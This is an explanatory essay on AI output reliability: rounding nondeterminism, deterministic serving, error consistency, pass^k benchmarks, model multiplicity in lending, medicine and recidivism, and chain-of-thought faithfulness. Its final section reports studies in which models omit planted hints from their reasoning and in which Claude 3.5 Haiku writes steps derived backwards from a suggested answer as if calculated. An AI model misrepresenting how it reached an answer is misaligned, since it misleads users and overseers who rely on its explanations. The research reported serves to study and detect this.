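Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after every addition, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is just over halfway to the next available number, so the result rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these three numbers.

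A network adds up long lists of products at every layer. To save time, a graphics chip (GPU) splits each list into parts, adds up the parts at the same time, then combines the totals. How it splits the list depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work, and how much work arrives at once.

A commercial server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies from moment to moment with the load on the server. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this variation as the main reason nearly all such services give varying results at temperature zero. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company rejects the common explanation that results vary because the chip adds up parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, since a typical pass through a language model usually contains no additions of that kind. The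 server might well give the same results for an identical batch, but users can neither see nor choose whose requests share a batch with theirs.

The same request can get a different answer even when the server is handling no other requests. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The chip then has fewer tokens to process in one pass, which can change how it splits the sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this effect by sending every request alone. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved test scores by up to 16.6 points, though typical shifts were smaller.

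In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the probabilities themselves. They ran the same questions in batches alongside different inputs, using four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights and several kinds of chip, including one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were similar in size for all four models.

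The softmax formula explains much of this pattern. If rounding raises one token's score by a small amount d and leaves the other scores alone, its probability p changes by about

p·(1 − p)·d

If rounding shifts a token's logit by a small amount d, the token's probability changes by about 0.25·d when that probability is 0.5, but by only about 0.01·d when it is 0.99. Rounding therefore has the most influence when the top tokens have similar probabilities.

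### A near tie between "know" and "have"

Yuan and colleagues ran the same question in BF16 at temperature zero under different hardware settings. At one position, two words had similar probabilities. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the program wrote "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have". After that word, the two runs were continuing different texts, so their probabilities could differ by far more than rounding alone would cause.

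Rounding is more likely to change a token somewhere in a long answer than in a short one. If it changed one token in a thousand, a 200-token answer would have an 82 percent chance of containing no such change, but a 10,000-token chain of thought would have almost no chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens were often very close in probability in reasoning models, which makes a change more likely at each step.

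They tested two small reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, in 12 hardware settings. The settings differed in the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Across the 12 settings, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

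Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three problems. The scores would vary about as much if a coin toss decided whether the model got each problem right, since the number of heads in 30 tosses has a standard deviation of 2.7. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 scores, but it suggests that setting the temperature to zero did little to make this model's score on this test more dependable.

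The effect on accuracy was much smaller elsewhere. The two ordinary models varied by less than two points on AIME. On MATH500, a 500-problem test, the same reasoning model varied by about one point, even though the text of its answers differed between settings for more than 90 percent of the problems. Most of these differences must have left the final answer unchanged or cancelled each other out in the average. In FP32, the text differed for only 2.2 percent of the problems. The researchers did not test models with more than 70 billion weights, so these figures can't be applied directly to large commercial models.

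Researchers can deal with this by running a test many times and reporting the average with its margin of error. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at random and averaged 64 runs on AIME, the reasoning model's BF16 score varied by only 0.4 points between settings. Researchers can also calculate in FP32, which takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 only for the calculation. It needs a third less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4 percent.

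A changed word matters more when a model acts on what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer service agent, a program in which a language model can look up accounts, issue refunds and escalate cases to a person. Given the same complaint, the agent might ask the customer a question in one run, check the account in another, and recommend escalation in a third. Each action returns different information, so the runs diverge further. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this if the account data change between runs.

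### What deterministic serving fixes

Engineers can remove the influence of other people's requests by using batch-invariant routines, which give the same result for a token regardless of the batch's size or the token's position in it. These routines must give up some of the shortcuts that make large batches fast. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why engineers had mostly kept deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

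By November 2026, the slowdown from deterministic serving had become much smaller. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the software picks a different routine, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Their system holds constant the few values that determine this choice. With Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than standard serving. Existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard serving.

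Even deterministic routines can give different results if the rest of the server feeds them different inputs. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache control which tokens and stored results reach each calculation, so the whole system has to be deterministic. A guarantee that results don't change with batching also doesn't cover a new type of chip or a new version of the model.

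Deterministic serving makes tests reproducible, and even *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making language models deterministic, accepts that repeatability helps with debugging and audits. But it does not give the model a better reason for its answer. Suppose that a deterministic server always calculates 46.65 percent for "have" and 46.64 percent for "know", and that the two words lead to different final answers. Every user who asks the question now gets the answer that follows from "have". The order in which a chip added some numbers still decided the answer, and that order has nothing to do with the question, so the answer is arbitrary even though it never changes.

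Deterministic serving also hides uncertainty from users. Someone who asks a question five times and gets two different answers knows that the model is uncertain. A deterministic server gives the same answer all five times even when the model is uncertain, so the user would have to ask for random samples to find out. Rewording the question can still change the answer, because even an extra space makes it a different input.

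### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model can be wrong in the same way every time, or only in some runs. In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic's fellows program and elsewhere proposed a way to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. They then define

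error-incoherence = (sum of the variances for all questions) / (sum of the errors for all questions)

The result is 0 if every mistake is the same in every run and 1 if all the error comes from inconsistency.

The formula is easiest to follow for a question with two possible answers, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right in a proportion p of its runs, its average squared error is 1 − p. Its average answer is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p·(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so the error-incoherence for a single question equals the share of right answers. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 percent, and a model that is always wrong has an error-incoherence of 0.

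Error-incoherence is therefore a share of the error, and it can rise while the error itself falls. Imagine two models that answer the same ten questions:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Questions it gets right half the time | 2 | 2 |
| Questions it always gets right | 4 | 7 |
| Total error | 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Total variance | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
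| Error-incoherence | 10% | 25% |

The newer model makes fewer than half as many errors as the older one, and its answers vary between runs on the same number of questions. Its error-incoherence is higher only because it no longer makes most of the older model's consistent mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU (a test of general knowledge), repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tests, their main measure uses a distance between probability distributions instead of squared differences, but they report similar patterns with squared error. They also varied the worked examples in the GPQA and MMLU prompts between samples, so part of the variance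 there comes from the prompt.

In all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers also split the answers to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

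That comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A run that has already gone wrong may become long because the model keeps trying new approaches. The experiment with reasoning budgets supports this reading. When the researchers let the models reason more, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

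Error-incoherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion weights, larger models were more accurate on MMLU. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but higher on the hardest ones, where bias decreased faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend for the hardest questions as noisy. It was clearer in small networks that they trained to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

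The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements only partly support this. The share of errors that are inconsistent does not show how many consistent ones remain, and consistent errors could be more dangerous even if they are rare. The researchers believe the goals in their tasks were mostly well specified, and they warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model toward the wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, so the benefit of majority voting depends on which kind of error a model makes.

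### Right once or right every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a task where somebody can check the attempts and keep a good one. A user who gets a single answer and cannot check it depends more on pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model has made n attempts and c of them were right, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

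pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that a model was right in five of six attempts. Its success rate for a single attempt, pass@1, is 83 percent. Any four of the six attempts include a right one, so pass@4 is 100 percent. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong attempt, so pass^4 is 33 percent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, describes a test built around this difference. The test has 544 elementary prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has one original, or seed, and three variants that test the same skill with different names, a different order or a different picture, so the correct answer may differ too. The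 researchers gave every prompt six times to each of 18 models, using the providers' default sampling settings and no outside tools.

Their main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right in four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers out of 16. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of right answers to the four prompts in six attempts, then

family pass^4 = [C(c₁, 4) · C(c₂, 4) · C(c₃, 4) · C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

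The reported score is the average over all 136 families. The table gives the results in percent for the top five models and two others, each at its highest tested reasoning level.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
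| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right but averaged 85.8 percent on whole families. Some of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model has a 97 percent chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its probability of getting four in a row right is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89, and its probability of getting 16 in a row right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61. The actual average is far above 61 percent, so the attempts were not independent. Most of the leading models' errors came from a few prompts that they failed repeatedly, and they got most of the other prompts right every time.

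GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its score is nearly the same whether it has to succeed in at least one of four attempts or in all four, so almost all of its errors are consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had mixed results on many more prompts. This difference fits the finding that larger Qwen3 models became less incoherent on easy questions. On average across the 18 models, prompts that a model failed in all six attempts accounted for about half of the shortfall in family pass^4, and prompts that it failed only sometimes accounted for the rest.

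A model can be brittle even when its errors are consistent. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four prompts, it usually had trouble with only one and got the other three right in all six attempts. A model that can count the mugs in three pictures but not in a fourth has the skill in some sense, yet it fails after a change that looks minor to a person. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, so some prompts were probably harder than they looked.

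About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as models in 2024 did with the small kiwis.

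These scores come from prompts chosen to be difficult for models in general, so they don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Of the 18 models in the final test, 16 came out after this selection, so the researchers did not choose the prompts to defeat those 16 in particular.

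The test also doesn't show that the leading models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each seed prompt without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least three of them got right. People's individual answers to these prompts were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the top models' single-attempt scores. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get four such prompts in a row right only 68 percent of the time. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score for family pass^4.

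## Would an equally accurate model have given another answer?

Even if a model gives the same answer on every run, that answer may depend on chance events in its training. A bank that trained two networks from different random weights could get equally accurate models that disagreed about particular applicants. Developers' choices, such as which records to include and which type of network to use, can have the same effect. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of equally accurate models that give different answers.

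In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the term more broadly, to include models that give identical answers for different reasons. They cite two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction in every case, although one based its predictions on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

Multiplicity arises because test accuracy rules out too few models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with similar test scores and nothing in the procedure favors the ones that would work best in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduced this sense of the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, yet two copies gave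 different labels to 16 percent of the test images on average. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs with objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on 51 percent. When the researchers heavily pixelated the ImageNet pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 2.4 points, and accuracy on the original images barely predicted which copies would do best on the pixelated ones. Two copies of BiT, a larger model trained on more data, still disagreed on 6 percent of ImageNet and 25 percent of ObjectNet.

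The seed can affect how heavily a network relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched people's ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor", and other jobs, as more similar to "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. If the training data alone determined how heavily a network relied on the shortcut, all the versions would have relied on it about equally.

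### How far can two good models disagree?

Suppose two models each decide the same 100 loan applications and get 90 right. If they misjudge the same ten people, they never disagree. If they misjudge ten different people each, they disagree about 20. In general, for yes-or-no decisions,

disagreement = 2·(e − s)

where e is the error rate of each model and s is the share of people whom both misjudge. With e at 10 percent, the disagreement can be anything from 0 to 20 percent, and the accuracy figures alone do not narrow it down. If the errors were independent, both models would misjudge about one person in 100, and they would disagree about 18.

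Separately trained networks usually share more errors than that. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that two networks trained from different seeds disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that the combined probabilities from many such networks match the actual frequencies. The two loan models would then disagree on ten applicants and share five errors.

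In the worst case, adding more models increases the share of applicants who get conflicting verdicts. If ten models are each 90 percent accurate and exactly one of them misjudges each applicant, any two models disagree about only 20 applicants in 100. But no applicant gets the same verdict from all ten, so everyone's result depends on which model the bank installed.

### Fifty versions of one diagnosis

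Lockfisch and colleagues measured how often this happens with medical images. They used five collections: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each collection, they trained 50 versions of each of four types of network, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. They trained another 500 models to compare network sizes, for a total of 1,500.

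An image counted as unstable if the 50 versions did not all give the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2 percent for blood cells with one type of network to 50 percent for breast ultrasound with another. Two versions picked at random would conflict on a smaller share of images, because one different diagnosis among the 50 is enough to make an image unstable.

Some of these models may also not be "equally valid." The researchers treated two models as equal if their test results were not statistically different, and by that standard all but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment matched the best of their group. But the breast ultrasound test has only 156 images, so a model that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 79 percent of the time can still count as equal. A more sensitive method, which compares two models image by image, separated many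 more. For CT scans with the ConvNeXt network, it found only 12 percent of the versions indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Some of the conflict is therefore between better and worse models. A hospital would still struggle to pick the better ones, because it has to choose with the data it has, and the versions that did best on the images set aside for choosing a model often did worse on the final test.

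Black and colleagues had argued that more complex models should disagree more, because they are more sensitive to chance differences in training. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million weights with a related one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of stable images rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three collections, accuracy and stability both changed by less than a point. Size seems to have improved stability only where it also improved accuracy. The share of stable X-rays barely changed, but about 5 percent of the images went from stable to unstable or the other way, so different patients were affected.

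The researchers also combined two, five or ten models into an ensemble that answers only when all its members agree and otherwise leaves the case to a doctor. If the two loan models were combined this way and shared five errors, they would agree on 90 applications and be right about 85 of those, or 94 percent. The other ten would go to a loan officer. But the five applicants whom both models misjudge would get the wrong answer without any warning. The medical ensembles were likewise more accurate on the images they answered, and usually more consistent with other ensembles of the same size, but they answered fewer. Some of the breast ultrasound ensembles became less consistent, and the X-ray ensembles still agreed on wrong diagnoses.

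Language models show a similar trade-off. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify text and tables of data. Their method sends a case to a person if the ensemble's decision is close, or if slight changes to the models' internal representation of the input shift their predictions. Checking an ensemble this way let through substantially fewer errors than checking a single model, but sent moderately more cases to people.

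### When many models mostly agree

Equally accurate models sometimes agree on most cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. From the records of 17,542 releases, they built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy. These were simple scoring systems that add up points, not deep networks. The points for individual factors varied considerably between models, yet two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 percent of the people released in 2019, and all 78 did so for nearly 70 percent. Most of the people whose predictions differed had scores near the threshold.

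The researchers suggest that their requirements helped by ruling out many unusual models. Every model had to give a lower score for progress in rehabilitation and have similar error rates for different groups. This is encouraging for anyone who can state such requirements in advance, but the evidence comes from one prison system and one simple type of model.

Models that usually agree can still make many errors. The scoring models that the search started from were right about 65 percent of the time on the 2019 releases. If the 78 models were about as accurate, the formula above implies that two of them would make the same mistake about roughly 30 percent of people. An error that all the models make doesn't depend on the random seed, but it is just as bad for the person misjudged.

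For disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score that any of the models gives, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. This policy wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who did not reoffend, down from 43 percent under the original scoring models, but it missed 31 percent of those who did, up from 17 percent. It settles disputed cases by a choice about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, which a court or a parliament can debate, rather than by an accident of training.

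### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a bank does not necessarily wrong an applicant when a random seed settles the decision. They considered several meanings of "arbitrary" and concluded that the complaint is usually that the lender's method serves the lender's own aims less well than it could. But a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. On their view, an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs someone only if it violates some other right. A bank that refuses people because of their race wrongs them, whether or not the refusal is arbitrary. An employer who announces one set of criteria and uses another may wrong the people who relied on the announcement.

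Black and colleagues object that multiplicity leaves the bank with no good answer when an applicant reasonably asks why they must accept this model's refusal if an equally accurate one would have approved them. The bank can't justify the refusal by citing its model's accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate. They also see multiplicity as an opportunity, because the bank can choose whichever of the equally accurate models treats different groups most evenly. They argue that American lending law already pushes banks to do so.

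The two positions are closer in medicine. Lockfisch and colleagues point out that patients arguably do have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent. Creel and Hellman's argument allows for independent rights of this kind. A patient can hardly give informed consent to a diagnosis that would have been different with another random seed.

Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a serious problem when many employers or lenders use the same model. If every bank applies the same odd rule, an applicant it rejects is shut out of credit altogether instead of losing a single loan. An exclusion that broad needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by picking at random among equally good models for each decision.

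On this view, multiplicity can protect people. Suppose any one model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant. If five banks share a model, the chance that all five refuse is also 10 percent. If they use five models with unrelated errors, it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Real models share many of their errors, so the true benefit would be much smaller. It disappears where everyone trains on the same flawed data, or where there is only one decision-maker, such as a country's immigration service, an example raised in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) bases the choice on which harm is worse in a given setting. Where uniform exclusion is the greater worry, it advises developers who have no principled reason for a choice to prefer an arbitrary option to the conventional one. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang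 and colleagues are more doubtful that having many equally good models will make outcomes less uniform or decisions fairer.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, go further and question whether a shared model excludes more people at all. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, one candidate will be left without a job whatever models the firms use, though using different models can change who that is. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether or not the firms share a model. The argument assumes a fixed number of places, which fits jobs better than loans. A bank can often lend to one more good applicant, so a second model may lead to an extra loan without anyone else losing theirs.

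Hedden and Raghavan do accept a different argument for variety, that several models of similar quality contain more information than one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had already proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many firms adopt the same model, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that model is the more accurate choice for each firm on its own.

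### Two scores for the same applicant

All of this assumes that the model's output decides the outcome, but often a person makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this situation in a field experiment at a selective American university, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They built two models to predict admission, both using decision trees rather than neural networks. One was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two, and their accuracy was similar. Each model sorted applicants into deciles, from 1 (least likely to be admitted) to 10 (most likely), and the two models put 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in different deciles. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model, without knowing which.

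Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. If officers were following the scores, one would expect the effect to grow steadily with the gap between them, but it did not.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point, but a rise from 4 to 5 percent would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment does show that officers did not simply follow whichever model's score they saw.

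The study cannot show why, but the officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or taken them seriously while discounting small differences. Either would have been easy, because the officers were experienced, they had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cutoff. Lee and colleagues warn that people without such expertise or discretion may respond quite differently, and they cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a contract usually has no such file to weigh against the answer, and may trust fluent prose more than a number from 1 to 10.

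When software makes the decision by itself, no human reviewer can keep a disagreement between models from changing the outcome. If the university had automatically rejected everyone in the bottom five deciles, an applicant whom one model put in the fifth decile and the other in the sixth would have been rejected or kept under consideration depending on which years of old applications the developers had used.

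## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A language model that assesses loan applications can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a decision. This reasoning is useful to a rejected applicant only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. This requires the answer to depend on the text and the text to mention whatever else affected the answer.

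The model that approves loans by postcode could fail in either way. It might compare income and repayment correctly in writing but approve the loan because of the postcode, so the comparison has no effect. Or the postcode might lead it to write that the applicant's job is secure, and that sentence might lead it to approve the loan. Deleting that sentence would change the decision, even though the text never mentions the postcode. Different tests detect these two failures, so a chain of thought can pass one test and fail another.

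### Planting a hint

One test is to ask a question twice, the second time with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

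Reasoning models later did somewhat better. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, marked the correct option in easy examples with a black square, then put the square next to a possibly wrong option in a new question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models, mentioned the square in only 3 percent of the cases where it followed the square. Reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google mentioned it in 17, 25 and 35 percent of such cases. In another study that year, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

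The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Besides its chain of thought, a reasoning model often gives a shorter explanation in the visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. A program then searched both texts for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

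| Where a word related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the visible answer contained no trace of the hint. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93 percent of its chains of thought but never in a visible answer, whereas Qwen3.5-27B used them in its chain of thought but not in its answer in only 20 percent of cases.

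These figures are rough. A model may use the word "professor" in its chain of thought while rejecting the professor's view. Young also counted every case in which a model chose the hinted wrong option, even if it would have chosen that option without the hint. In a companion study, changing only how the texts were judged shifted the measured rate of faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

A hint test can show that a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer, but not that the rest of the text had no effect. The rates it measures also don't carry over to ordinary questions, because most of those contain no leaked answer keys.

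### A sum done one way and explained another

When nobody has planted a hint, researchers have to look inside the network to find out what the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a team did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The team built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, in which each unit responds to a recognizable feature, such as a number that ends in 9. They then traced which features raised the score of the answer, 95.

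The model used two routes at once. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum of roughly 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The two routes resemble the partial rules that other researchers found in small open models.

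When the team asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as schools teach. The trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to calculate separately, without such examples.

An experiment on another text supports the trace. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year in certain journal citations, where the year depends on the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore does part of the calculation.

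The example concerns an explanation that the model gave after it had already answered. If a model writes out the carrying steps before it answers, it may well use the digits it has written. The method also captures only a fraction of what the network computes. A researcher needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could check a 10,000-token chain of thought this way.

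The same team did trace some short chains of thought written before the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace contained the step that the model wrote down, the square root of 64. In a harder problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the team changed the suggested result, the written steps changed to match it, which showed that the model had derived the steps from the suggested answer, although a reader would think they led to it.

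### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that answer. Researchers look for such cases with a probe, a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from the model's internal activity. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with two other ways of predicting the answer partway through a chain of thought. One cuts the text off and makes the model answer immediately. The other has Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the answer, if any, that the text points to. The paper tests two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

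On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find the answer in the text. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, a graduate-level test, all three predictions started near chance accuracy and improved together as the text went on.

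The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the course of the text. A value of 0 means that the rates were the same, as one would expect if the model worked out its answer in the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between easy and hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe was less accurate early in the text for smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

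Text written after the model reaches an early answer can still serve as a check, but that check rarely mattered on MMLU. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, the model used 68 percent fewer tokens and kept 97 percent of its original performance.

Changes of mind in the text were better evidence of what was happening inside the model. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realized something. On MMLU, these made up 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, and 4.5 percent in other responses. Changes of mind therefore tended to accompany internal uncertainty, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't justify the summary's phrase "almost exclusively". Their timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations often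 followed a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS-120B, changes of mind tended to come before the shift.

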